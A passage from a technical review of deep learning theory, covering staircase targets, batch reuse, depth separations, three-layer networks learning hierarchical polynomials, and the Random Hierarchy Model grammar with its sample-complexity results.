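| x_1x_2x_3 + x_1⋯x_6 | 3 | at least d⁶ | d² |
| x_1 + x_1x_2 + … + x_1⋯x_6 | 1 | at least d⁶ | d |

When d is 100, adding one intermediate term to the product reduces the number of examples the network needs from ten billion to ten thousand. A kernel method doesn't benefit from the extra term, because the number of examples it needs depends on the degree.

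The kernel bounds are proved. Abbe and colleagues also prove a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time using a rule that keeps the weights bounded, on certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs. They also trained both layers together on a target whose four products bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The error dropped as the network learned each product in turn, with long plateaus between drops. Whether networks trained on real data learn in such an order is a separate empirical question.

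### Stages without depth

In the 2021 proof, each longer product sits in a higher layer, much as wheels sit above edges in the usual account. The 2022 and 2023 theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, where the stages occur only in time. The same units acquire weight on x_1, then on x_2, and so on, and then the output layer fits a function of those few inputs. These theorems therefore support the claims about learning order and efficiency relative to kernel methods, but they do not show that depth helps.

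Staged learning does not require a neural network. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) fits a kernel predictor and measures how strongly it responds to each input coordinate. It then scales up the coordinates with strong responses and fits a new predictor to fresh examples. One target is x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4, where the input has 500 coordinates. With samples of about 270 examples, the first fit responds mainly to x_1 and x_2, and later rounds also identify x_3 and x_4.

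This procedure succeeds in a fixed number of rounds with slightly more than d^(Leap − 1/2) examples per round. That is fewer than the network theorems require at leap 1, but more than they require at higher leaps. In the paper's experiments, the procedure usually beat networks of two to six layers, and at worst roughly matched them. Each round is a kernel method, but the whole procedure is not, because the labels in one round change the features available in the next. A network with a single hidden layer can also revise its features.

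Depth can matter more when the number of relevant inputs grows with d. Guarantees based on the leap then become worse than polynomial, as *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) notes. A deep network might avoid this by using whole products as building blocks. The hierarchical staircase functions in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) are based on this idea, since each new product in them can combine several earlier ones.

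### Using the same examples twice

The exponents above apply when training uses each example once, but in practice training usually reuses the data many times. In 2023 Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to about d^max(Leap/2, 1). Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). They showed that for a broad class of targets with Gaussian inputs, two gradient steps on the same batch are enough for the hidden layer to find the relevant directions, with a batch size proportional to d regardless of the leap.

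Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of the input along a single relevant direction. The average of yz is zero, so the first gradient step gives no information about the direction. But that step adds a small multiple of each example to the weights, and the multiple depends on the example's label. When the same example is used again, the unit's weighted sum for it has shifted by an amount that depends on y. The second gradient therefore contains non-linear functions of y, some of which correlate with z. For instance, the average of y³z is 324.

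In a simulation with input dimension d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, training that reused the same examples found the direction in two steps, while training on fresh batches did not find it. One-pass training on single examples would need on the order of d², or 25 million, examples.

Some symmetric targets remain hard. If y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, every function of y has the same value at z and −z, so none correlates with z. The product of three Gaussian inputs is hard for a similar reason, since flipping the signs of two of them leaves it unchanged. Transforming the label doesn't help with parities of plus-or-minus-one inputs either, because their labels take only two values and any function of the label is therefore the label rescaled and shifted.

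Part of the difficulty of a large leap is therefore specific to one way of training. The matching lower bounds apply to learners restricted to querying averages of y times a function of the input, and reusing a batch gets around that restriction. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) adds that even bounds for general statistical queries can be brittle, because they allow the errors in the answers to be chosen adversarially, whereas the errors in real stochastic gradients come from random sampling.

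### When shallow networks do no better than chance

Telgarsky's sawtooth had the same problem, a lack of correlation. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) examines whether this happens more generally when shallow networks fail badly. Its main example is the Cantor set, built by starting with the interval from 0 to 1 and removing the middle third of every remaining interval, n times. Points in the remaining intervals have label +1, and points in the gaps have label −1. A deep network of fixed width can separate the two by folding the intervals onto one another, while a shallow network needs width exponential in n.

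How well a shallow network can approximate the labels depends on where the negative examples lie. It can beat chance by correctly classifying those in the large gaps from the first rounds, if there are many, but it can barely beat chance if all of them are in the tiny gaps from the last round. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in the latter case, for large enough n, the gradient of a randomly initialised deep network is exactly zero with high probability. No unit's output changes slope inside any of the small intervals that contain the data, so the network is linear on each interval and the two classes' contributions to the gradient cancel.

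For ten layers of width 100 and a probability of 90 per cent, the theorem's condition requires n to be at least 39. The remaining intervals are then about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ wide, too fine for the usual 64-bit numbers to resolve. Experiments with a two-dimensional set and n = 5 also showed the effect at a practical scale. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, sufficiently wide five-layer networks made almost no errors, and deeper networks were more accurate than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the negative examples moved into the finest gaps. For a fractal made of triangles, however, the position of the negative examples made no difference to the accuracy of wide networks.

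Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, gradient training of deep networks fails on targets where shallow networks stay exponentially close to chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for depth-3 networks, which have two hidden layers. If no depth-3 network can noticeably beat a trivial guess, gradient descent on a deep network with standard initial weights makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps. This is because depth-3 networks can approximate the deep network's derivatives ∂N/∂θ near the starting point, so a target that correlated with one of those derivatives would also correlate with a depth-3 network. The theorem applies to Telgarsky's sawtooth with its values rounded to +1 and −1.

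Malach and colleagues also prove that statistical-query algorithms can efficiently do better than chance on a class of targets exactly when some kernel method of polynomial size can approximate those targets slightly better than chance. The four-term staircase meets this condition because x_1 alone accounts for a quarter of its variance. Parities of unknown subsets don't meet it, although a network with one hidden layer can represent each of them.

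The theorem about gradient descent has narrow assumptions. It concerns exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs, and the depth-3 networks may have a width exponential in the input dimension. It does not cover Eldan and Shamir's target, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate in part. It does not cover Safran's targets either, though they seem harder for gradient descent to learn, because a polynomial-width network one layer too shallow barely improves on a constant guess. Where the theorem applies, a useful separation needs a target that shallow networks can approximate well enough to give the gradient a direction, but not so well that the extra layers are unnecessary.

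## What three-layer networks gain from an intermediate feature

The smallest hierarchical targets that can meet this condition have two levels. The label is y = g(h(x)), where h is a non-linear feature of a high-dimensional input x and g is a function of one number. A network with two hidden layers can compute h in the first and g in the second. It is called a three-layer network because the output layer is counted too, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.

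### Why the labels reveal the inner function

Suppose x has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, h is a quadratic in them, and y = h³ − 2h. The label has degree six in x, and a general polynomial of that degree has about 1.7 billion coefficients, while the quadratic has 5,050 and a cubic in h has four. Learning h first again leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate, provided h can be learned from the labels.

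They do when h is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, because h is then approximately Gaussian. If h is also normalized to have mean 0 and variance 1, then h² − 1 and h³ − 3h are almost uncorrelated with every quadratic in x, including h. Since the label equals h + (h³ − 3h), its best quadratic approximation is h. A learner can fit a quadratic to the labels, which takes on the order of d² examples in d dimensions, and then fit the labels as a cubic function of the result.

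For other choices of g, the quadratic fit returns c·h, where c is the average of g(z)z over a standard Gaussian z. If the label were h³ − 3h, c would be zero and the fit would return almost nothing, although only one coefficient has changed. c is also zero for h².

### Two early separations

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) avoided the problem in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* by including the inner function in the label. Their target is F(x) + αG(F(x)), where F is a simple main part, G is more complicated and α is small. The learner is a three-layer residual network, in which the first hidden layer's output also goes straight to the output layer. Stochastic gradient descent trains both hidden layers at the same time, and the guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs.

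If F is linear and G is a polynomial of fixed degree k, the network reaches a squared error of about α⁴ with a number of examples N proportional to d. For some simple input distributions and nearly all targets of this kind, no kernel method gets below α², even with N^(k/2) examples. When α is 0.1, the two errors are about 0.0001 and 0.01. But N also contains a factor of 1/α⁸, which is a hundred million at this α. Because F is only linear in this comparison, the theorem leaves open whether a two-layer network could do as well.

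*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) directly compares a stronger network with a weaker one. The target is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside, so h is the length of the input and g is a threshold. The stronger network has one hidden layer of fixed random units and clips their weighted sum to between 0 and 1. For suitable distributions that depend only on the input's length, gradient descent on the output weights reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

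For one family of such distributions, any algorithm that returns a two-layer network without the clipping has a mean squared error of at least a constant times 1/d⁴, unless it runs for exponential time. With 100 coordinates, 1/d⁴ is one hundred-millionth, so this bound rules out only extremely accurate solutions. A second theorem, for another family, shows that standard gradient descent on a two-layer network cannot efficiently get below a constant error. This error bound is stronger, but it applies to a narrower class of methods. Safran and Lee believe their results are the first proof that an advantage in approximation persists after training. But the hidden layer never changes, so the stronger network benefits from its extra non-linearity without learning an intermediate feature.

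### Learning a quadratic feature

*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) proves that training can find h. The first layer is random and fixed. A single gradient step on the second layer roughly picks out the part of the target that the random features fit most easily. That part is h when the target is g(h) with a suitable quadratic h, for the reason above. The output layer then fits g. The procedure needs about d⁴ examples, whatever the degree of g.

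In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) reduced the number of examples needed from d⁴ to d², which is the best possible because h has about d²/2 coefficients. Their theorem also covers a large subclass of features of degree k, for which their method needs about d^k examples, while kernel methods need d^(kq) when g has degree q. For the cubic of a quadratic in 100 coordinates, ignoring constants, their method needs 10⁴ examples, the single gradient step 10⁸ and a kernel method 10¹².

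The label may also depend on several features. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a polynomial g of degree p in r quadratic features. One gradient step on about d⁴ examples recovers the space the features span. Fitting g then takes at most r^(O(p)) more examples, regardless of d. A new task that used the same features could therefore skip the gradient step and the d⁴ examples it needs. Kernel methods need d^(2p) examples, so this guarantee improves on them only when p is at least 3.

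The evidence against two-layer networks is weaker than the evidence against kernels. For kernels, the sample sizes are lower bounds. For two-layer networks, Nichani et al. and Wang et al. compare their results with earlier guarantees, which required either a number of examples whose exponent grew with p or a target that depended on only a few directions. A better analysis could therefore narrow the gap.

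### Reducing the dimension in steps

In these three results the first layer stays random. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train it as well, on targets that also have a linear level. They call the simplest kind single-index Gaussian hierarchical targets, or SIGHT. Such a target maps a Gaussian input x to a label in three steps:

1. Compute z = Wx, the components of x along d^ε perpendicular directions, where ε is between 0 and 1.
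2. Apply a polynomial P of degree k to every component of z, and combine the results into one number, h = (a_1P(z_1) + a_2P(z_2) + …)/√(d^ε).
3. Output y = g(h).

In the multi-index version, MIGHT, the label depends on a fixed number r of quantities like h instead of one.

The running example has g = tanh, P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z) and ε = 1/2. With 10,000 input coordinates, there are 100 hidden directions. The label contains parts of degree 2 and 3, which come from h itself, and parts of degree 6 and above, which come from the curvature of tanh. Up to constant factors, each learner should need the following numbers of examples to learn these parts.

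| Learner | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 6 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ or more |
| Two-layer network | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² or more |
| Three-layer network | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

A kernel method needs about d^κ examples to learn a part of degree κ. A network of either depth can first reduce the 10,000 inputs to 100 by learning the 100 directions, which takes about a million examples because W has 10,000 × 100 entries. The two-layer network then behaves like a kernel method with 100 inputs, so it still needs about 100⁶ examples to learn a part of degree six. The three-layer network can instead learn h, a cubic in those 100 variables, from about 100³ examples, after which it only has to learn a function of one variable.

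Most of the saving over the kernel method in this example comes from learning W, which requires only one hidden layer. The value of the second hidden layer depends on how far g is from linear. If h has variance 1, the linear part c·h accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance of tanh(h), and the two-layer network can fit that part with a million examples. For a step function that jumps from −1 to 1, the share is 64 per cent, which leaves more for the extra layer to fit.

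### What Dandi and colleagues prove

The main theorem concerns three-layer networks and SIGHT targets. Apart from arbitrarily small additions to the exponents, it needs d^(1+ε) examples for the first layer and d^(kε) for the second, while the number for the output layer can grow more slowly than any fixed power of d. The theorem's training procedure treats the layers in turn:

- The first layer takes a number of gradient steps that grows only as a power of log d, each on a fresh batch. Each unit's weights turn towards their own projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W. The layer ends up computing random mixtures of z_1, z_2 and so on, and it does not isolate any single direction.
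- The second layer takes one large gradient step, after which its units carry h.
- Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, fits the output layer.

The procedure preconditions the step on the second layer by rescaling the gradient with the inverse of the features' covariance. Dandi and colleagues note that a single step would need d^(2kε) examples without this rescaling. In the running example, that is 10¹² instead of 10⁶, which would eliminate the advantage over the two-layer network.

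The theorem also requires all the coefficients a_i to equal 1, P to have a degree-two part but no linear part, and c to be nonzero. In addition, g must have no component between degree 2 and degree k. Strictly speaking, this excludes the running example, because tanh has a degree-three component. Dandi and colleagues consider this condition technical and think a longer proof could remove it. The two-layer row of the table is a heuristic expectation, not a lower bound for every way of training such a network.

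Their simulations are less restrictive. On a steeper version of the tanh target, kernel regression beat chance only after about d²/2 examples. Two-layer and three-layer networks both began to improve at about d^1.5, but the three-layer networks reached a lower error than the theory allows for a two-layer network with that much data. Training all the layers at once with ordinary backpropagation worked about as well as training them in turn. With both methods, the hidden layers began to correlate with W and h near d^1.5 examples, as the theory predicts.

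For MIGHT targets, only the recovery of W is proved. Dandi and colleagues also define deeper targets, in which the features at each level split into blocks and each block produces one feature of the next level. They expect the dimension to shrink level by level. With 10,000 inputs, 100 linear features, 10 features above them and cubic polynomials throughout, they expect the first level to need on the order of 10⁶ examples, the second 10⁷, and the third no further examples. They prove only that one preconditioned step recovers the last feature if the network already has the features just below it. Ren and colleagues describe this as a partial and conditional guarantee.

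### Features that stay hidden

The constant c measures how clearly a single feature shows in the label. The compositional information exponent extends the idea to several features and to any level of the target. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* credits it to Dandi and colleagues and defines it using the true intermediate features. To compute it, one multiplies the features of one level together q at a time and correlates each product with the label. The exponent is the smallest q for which the sum of the squared correlations does not vanish as d grows.

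The exponent of h is 1 for the label tanh(h) and 2 for the label h² − 1. In the running example, the linear features z_1, z_2 and so on have exponent 2. Each of their squares correlates only weakly with the label, but there are 100 of them and their small correlations add up.

If three independent features determine the label through y = sign(h_1h_2h_3), the exponent is 3, because neither single features nor pairs correlate with the label. Dandi and colleagues give this as a target their theorem excludes. They expect reusing batches to relax the requirement in many cases, as it does for two-layer networks. As with parities, reuse would not help here, because the label takes only two values. The condition on c recurs in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), which studies a related target with a power law in its second layer and also assumes that g has a nonzero linear part.

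### Eigenvectors in place of gradient steps

Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, replace gradient descent with an explicit calculation, which separates the recovery of features from the difficulties of optimisation. Their target computes d^ε random polynomials of degree k from the input, then one random quadratic in those polynomials, and finally applies g. Suppose k is 2, g leaves its input unchanged, d is 100 and ε is 1/2. The label is then a quadratic in ten hidden quadratics, and has degree four in x. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

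1. For every example, compute the 5,050 basic quadratic terms of x, adjusted to be uncorrelated.
2. For each pair of terms, average the label times their product, with a correction for the mean. This gives a 5,050 × 5,050 matrix.
3. Keep the ten eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in size. They should span the ten hidden quadratics.
4. Do the same with the ten recovered features, whose 10 × 10 matrix gives the final quadratic.
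5. Fit the label as a function of the resulting number.

The hidden quadratics have about 50,000 coefficients, and the predicted number of examples is d^(2+ε), or 100,000. A kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell at sample sizes near the predicted scale. With 100 coordinates and a million examples, ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the others.

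Because the matrix records pairs of features, the method does not require any single hidden quadratic to correlate with the label. With only one hidden quadratic, the target is essentially the square of a quadratic, the case where the simple fit failed. The same counting suggests that about d² examples would be enough.

The proofs do not yet establish all of this. For ε below 1/3, Tabanelli and colleagues show that the large matrix is accurate when measured along the true features, and that the second stage works if it receives the true features. They conjecture but do not prove that the leading eigenvectors recover those features, and their proofs do not cover the simulated case of ε = 1/2. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, which shares three authors with their paper, states that recovery at the same scale has been proved for a closely related procedure, but Tabanelli and colleagues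 still list recovery as open in the later revision of their paper.

### How far the results carry

Apart from the two early separations, the guarantees above assume inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, and this affects both sides of the comparison. For the network, such inputs make h approximately Gaussian, so a low-degree fit to the label recovers h and little else. Dandi and colleagues warn that with other data a high-degree polynomial may concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, in which case counting parameters can give the wrong answer. For the kernel method, the d^κ requirement applies to inputs that vary equally in all d directions. Photographs with 10,000 pixels vary much more in some directions than in others, so 10²⁴ is not an estimate of what a kernel method would need for them.

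The fully proved cases also involve at most two hidden layers, so they cannot explain why a network with fifty layers might do better than one with three. There are proofs for many levels, including those by Ren and colleagues and in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, but they cover other kinds of target.

Most of the proofs also assume that the layers are trained one at a time. Simulations by Dandi and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference on their targets, but it can matter for others. On the target F + αG(F), a first layer trained alone may learn F only to within an error of about α. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a second layer trained afterwards might be unable to correct the error, because its only input is this inaccurate version of F.

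## Learning data generated by a random grammar

In the theorems about three-layer networks, the input is noise and only the label has a hierarchy. Another line of research builds the hierarchy into the data by starting with the label and using rules to expand it, level by level, into the input. This makes the data claim precise and tasks with many levels easy to define. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model. Theorists now have detailed experiments on this model and a proof that deep networks can learn it.

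### From a label to a string of symbols

The model is a simple context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of its neighbours. It has n_c labels and L levels, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every label or symbol has m rules, each of which replaces it with s symbols from the next level down. After L rounds of replacement, the label has become a string of d = s^L symbols, which is the network's input. The rules are drawn at random once, and all the data follow them. They must be unambiguous, meaning that no two symbols can produce the same group of s symbols, so someone who knew the rules could always work backwards from the string to the label. Non-ambiguity requires mv ≤ v^s, because v symbols form only v^s groups of length s.

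The following small grammar has two labels, two levels, three symbols per level and two rules for each symbol, with s = 2.

| Label or symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | P Q | R P |
| Label 2 | Q Q | P R |
| P | a b | c a |
| Q | b b | a c |
| R | c c | b a |

The first rule for label 1 gives P Q. The second rule for P and the first for Q then produce the string c a b b. If we had used the first rule for P instead, the string would have been a b b b, with the same label. Groups that come from the same symbol, such as "ab" and "ca", are synonyms. Each label in this grammar produces eight strings, but the number grows very quickly with the number of levels. With n_c = v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the labels together produce 8⁸ strings, or about 16.8 million.

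The learner sees strings and labels but never P, Q or R, though in the small grammar it can recover them by counting. Half of the strings that begin with "ab" have label 1, as do half of those with "ca". No string that begins with "bb" or "ac" has label 1, while every string that begins with "cc" or "ba" does. The six pairs therefore form three groups of synonyms. If the learner gives each group a name, it can rewrite every four-symbol string as a two-symbol string, and the label is much easier to learn from two symbols. In a deeper grammar it could repeat the procedure until it reached the label.

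Cagnetta and colleagues designed the model to exclude several other explanations of how networks learn from high-dimensional data. The label depends on all d symbols, so finding a few relevant directions is not enough. Changing a single symbol can change the label, so the target is not smooth. When mv equals v^s, every possible string occurs, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface.

### Earlier models built on trees

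*Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) takes the idea of a generating tree from evolution. Each leaf is a species with a DNA-like sequence, so the tree connects different examples, whereas in the Random Hierarchy Model each example has its own tree. A child inherits each letter of its parent's sequence with probability λ and otherwise gets a random letter. The learner must label all the species, given the labels of a few.

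Mossel calls an algorithm shallow if it uses only simple statistics of the labelled data, such as how often each letter occurs at each place under each label. Suppose every node has b children. When bλ² is below 1, there are problems on which shallow algorithms barely beat guessing. When bλ is above 1 and the alphabet is large enough, an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the tree and label the species correctly, provided the labelled examples are suitably placed. Both inequalities hold when b = 3 and λ = 0.5. However, the efficient algorithm is not a neural network, so the result does not show that training one would work.

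In *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) model each example as a tree. They start with a tiny image whose pixels stand for things like sky and grass. Each pixel expands into a patch of a larger image, whose pixels expand in turn. Their learning algorithm works upwards from the final image. It clusters similar patches, trains a small network to predict the label from the clusters, keeps that network's first layer and repeats the process. For any given label and position, patches that come from the same kind of pixel are equally common, so gradient descent changes their representations in the same way.

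The proof relies on strong assumptions that real photographs do not satisfy. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz nevertheless tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 73.4 per cent of the test images correctly, while a comparable network with ordinary training reached 75.9 per cent. When they replaced the training step with random projections, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent, so using the labels to group patches improved accuracy substantially.

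A year later, in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied trees of logic gates. They proved that layerwise training can learn such a tree efficiently if, among other conditions, every gate that affects the output correlates sufficiently with the label. In an experiment, a network with one hidden layer failed to learn the parity of five out of 128 fair bits, but succeeded when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, which gives every relevant bit a slight correlation with the label.

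Some of the circuits that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's network can learn would need exponentially many units in a two-layer network with bounded weights. They believed this was the first proof of both a depth separation and efficient learning on the same data. Safran and Lee made a similar claim two years later. The wiring of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's network copies the tree of gates, which gives the network considerable information about the target.

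### How many examples reveal the synonyms

The Random Hierarchy Model builds on these ideas by choosing the rules at random. For typical rules, one can calculate how strongly a group of input symbols correlates with the label, and therefore how many examples a learner needs to detect the correlation. Cagnetta and colleagues consider one patch, a group of s neighbouring symbols, and compare two fluctuations.

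1. The signal comes from the rules. For a given label, the grammar makes L successive choices among m rules to produce the patch, so there are m^L possible sequences of choices. They lead to mv different patches, which gives each patch m^L/(mv) sequences on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from this average by a typical relative amount of 1/√(m^L/(mv)). Synonyms share the same deviation, while other patches usually have different ones.
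2. The noise comes from having a finite sample. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c m v) have a given label and a given patch. The relative sampling error in this count is about 1/√(P/(n_c m v)).

The signal exceeds the noise when P/(n_c m v) is larger than m^L/(mv), which means when P is larger than

P* = n_c m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels out. In the example with n_c = v = m = 8 and L = 3, there are 64 possible pairs and 512 sequences of choices, or eight per pair. The frequency of a pair under one label therefore deviates from the average by about 35 per cent. The predicted sample of 4,096 strings contains about eight examples of each combination of label and pair, so the sampling error in each frequency is also about 35 per cent. This sample is 1/4,096 of all the strings the grammar can produce.

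This short argument treats the m^L sequences as independent. A longer calculation that accounts for their dependence gives the same result when m and n_c are large. In the simplified setting that Cagnetta and colleagues analyse, using all the patches in a string instead of one does not help, because averaging over positions weakens the signal and the noise equally.

They also show that gradient descent can make use of these counts. Consider a two-layer network that receives only the first patch, with a separate input for every possible patch. The first gradient step changes a hidden unit's response to patch μ in proportion to

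Σ_α a_α (N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c)/P,

where N(μ, α) is the number of examples with patch μ and label α, N(μ) is the total over all labels, and a_α is the unit's fixed output weight for label α. As the sample grows, synonyms approach the same frequencies and the unit therefore responds to them in the same way.

Once the learner has merged the lowest-level synonyms, it has one fewer level of the grammar to learn. The same calculation for the shorter strings gives n_c m^(L−1) examples, so the higher levels need fewer examples and the lowest level determines the total.

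A learner that cannot merge synonyms has to treat their combinations as separate cases, so Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to need a sizeable share of all the strings. When s = 2 and n_c = v = m, there are m^(2^L) strings in total. For m = 4 and L = 3, the leading terms are 4³ = 64 training examples for a deep network and 4⁸ = 65,536 for a shallow one. The factor for the four labels raises the deep network's figure to 256, and the shallow figure already includes it.

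An algorithm that compares the frequencies of all the labels at once and explicitly clusters the patches should need only about √n_c · m^L examples, rather than n_c m^L. In simulations with three-level grammars, the learning curves of such an algorithm fitted the smaller number better. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether end-to-end training can do as well.

### What the experiments measured

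Most of the experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch. The networks had L hidden layers and an output layer, with patches that matched the groups of symbols in the grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues made the layers wide and scaled the weights to keep the networks out of the lazy regime. They trained all the layers together by stochastic gradient descent until the training error was nearly zero, and averaged the results over ten combinations of random grammar and initial weights. They considered a network to have learned the task when its test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing.

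The number of examples required closely followed n_c m^L as the number of levels, rules and symbols changed. In a separate series with two levels, 256 symbols and 23 rules per symbol, it grew in proportion to the number of labels. Fully connected networks, whose wiring contains no information about the groups, also learned the task. They needed about s^L times as many examples as networks whose wiring matches the tree, or eight times as many for L = 3 and s = 2.

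Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether the networks merge synonyms by replacing every patch in an input with a random synonym and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. They divided the average squared change by the average squared difference between the activations for two unrelated inputs. The ratio is near 0 if the replacement barely changes the layer's activations, and near 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated input would.

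In the second layer, this sensitivity fell as the training set grew. The curves for different grammars dropped at very different sample sizes, but they collapsed onto one another when plotted against P/(n_c m^L). The networks thus became insensitive to synonyms at the predicted number of examples, and their test error fell at the same point.

In networks trained on data from a three-level grammar with n_c = v = m = 8, the second layer was the first to ignore replacements at the lowest level, the third layer was the first to ignore those at the next level, and so on. This is good evidence for the representation claim on this kind of data. However, simpler features did not need noticeably smaller training sets than complex ones. Insensitivity to all levels appeared at about the same number of examples because, by the calculation above, a sample large enough for the lowest level is more than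 large enough for the others. These measurements compare networks with different training sets, so they do not show the order in which a single network learns its features.

Two further experiments help to identify what the networks rely on:

- In the lazy regime, a convolutional network with the right depth and wiring still had a substantial error when the training set contained almost all the strings. With small samples it did as well as an ordinary network, since it could use the correlations between patches and labels, but it could not build further features from them. Depth and suitable wiring are therefore not enough without feature learning.
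- In grammars constructed so that every patch was equally common under every label, ordinary deep networks also failed. Their error stayed close to that of guessing even with more than 90 per cent of the strings, particularly when v was above 2. Parity is a special case of such a grammar.

There is much less evidence about shallow networks. Cagnetta and colleagues trained two-layer networks only on grammars with L = s = 2 and n_c = v = m, and they used an easier criterion, a test error 70 per cent of that from guessing. The number of training examples needed to meet it grew in proportion to v⁴, the total number of strings. For the same grammars, the formula for deep networks gives v³, a factor of v fewer. The much larger gap at three or more levels is an extrapolation from this case.

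### A theorem for any number of levels

Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with L layers can learn an L-level grammar from O(m^((1+o(1))L)) examples. The o(1) term vanishes as the strings become longer, so the exponent approaches L. The required width and number of gradient steps are polynomial in m^L and the other sizes.

The theorem assumes that the grammar is non-ambiguous, that every symbol has m rules, that no patch is too rare, and that patches which are not synonyms have sufficiently different label frequencies. For a patch ℓ levels below the label, the difference must be at least on the order of m^(−ℓ/2), the scale of the signal in the heuristic argument. The rules need not be random, but Ren and colleagues prove that random rules satisfy the label-frequency condition with high probability when m and v grow like log d and L grows no faster than log d/log log d,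 where d is the length of the string. Their random draw keeps all symbols equally common in the first position of a patch.

Each layer of the network consists of a fixed random non-linear map followed by a trainable matrix of weights. Training starts with the bottom layer:

1. Use the first patch alone to predict the label, by least squares with a penalty on large weights.
2. Freeze the resulting matrix and apply it to every patch in the string.
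3. Rescale each output so that its entries sum to 1, and pass the outputs to the next layer, which repeats the procedure on patches of s outputs.

In the small grammar, the best prediction from "ab" or "ca" is (½, ½), meaning that both labels are equally likely. The best prediction is (0, 1) from "bb" or "ac", and (1, 0) from "cc" or "ba". The strings c a b b and a b b b therefore both become (½, ½), (0, 1). The network has given P and Q distinct names, though it has not recovered the symbols themselves. In the second half of a string, "bb" leaves the label undecided, so (0, 1) would be a poor prediction there. This does no harm, because the next layer only needs the names to be consistent.

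With a limited sample, the names are slightly wrong, and above the bottom layer a symbol's name also varies a little with the string that it produced. The random map prevents these errors from growing. It computes cosines and sines of random weighted sums of its inputs. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the inner product of their images is about exp(−r²/(2σ²)). Ren and colleagues choose σ larger than the errors and smaller than the gaps between different names. For example, a gap of 4σ gives an inner product of 0.0003, while an error of σ/20 gives 0.999. The map therefore sends different patches to almost perpendicular vectors and slightly different versions of the same patch to almost identical ones.

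When the next matrix fits the labels, it can average them separately for each patch. The accuracy of its outputs depends mainly on the number of examples, and the accuracy required of the layer below depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of those outputs. This avoids the problem in Poggio's general construction, where the error bound can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

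A layer ℓ levels below the label needs a number of examples proportional to m^ℓ. With m = 8 and three levels, the layers need examples in the ratio 512:64:8 from bottom to top, so the bottom layer uses most of the data. This agrees with the heuristic calculation. The theorem establishes how the requirement grows, but its bound is too loose to show how many examples a particular grammar needs. The bound also contains factors including v²m²sL. For n_c = v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these raise 512 to 12.6 million, before constants, logarithms and the strength of the signal are included. The experimental law predicts 4,096 examples for the same grammar, which has only 16.8 million strings.

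### Conditions for learning one layer at a time

Ren and colleagues generalise the proof into a principle they call shallow-to-deep chaining. They propose three conditions under which a suitable network trained one layer at a time should learn a hierarchical target efficiently.

- **Correlation.** The label must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target. A grammar in which label 1 produced P Q or Q P, and label 2 produced P P or Q Q, would fail this condition in the same way as parity.
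- **Clean signal.** When a lower layer fits the label, it must not absorb part of what the higher layers should compute. In the grammar, the random choices that produce different versions of a patch are independent of the label once the patch is known. A layer therefore cannot improve its predictions by exploiting those differences. Other targets lack this protection, and training one layer at a time can then fail.
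- **Weak identifiability.** A layer that fits the label must also produce features that the next layer can use. If P and Q were equally common under each label, the bottom layer could predict as well as possible from the first patch and still give both the same name, although the next layer might need to distinguish them. The features do not have to be the true ones, as the names in the small grammar show.

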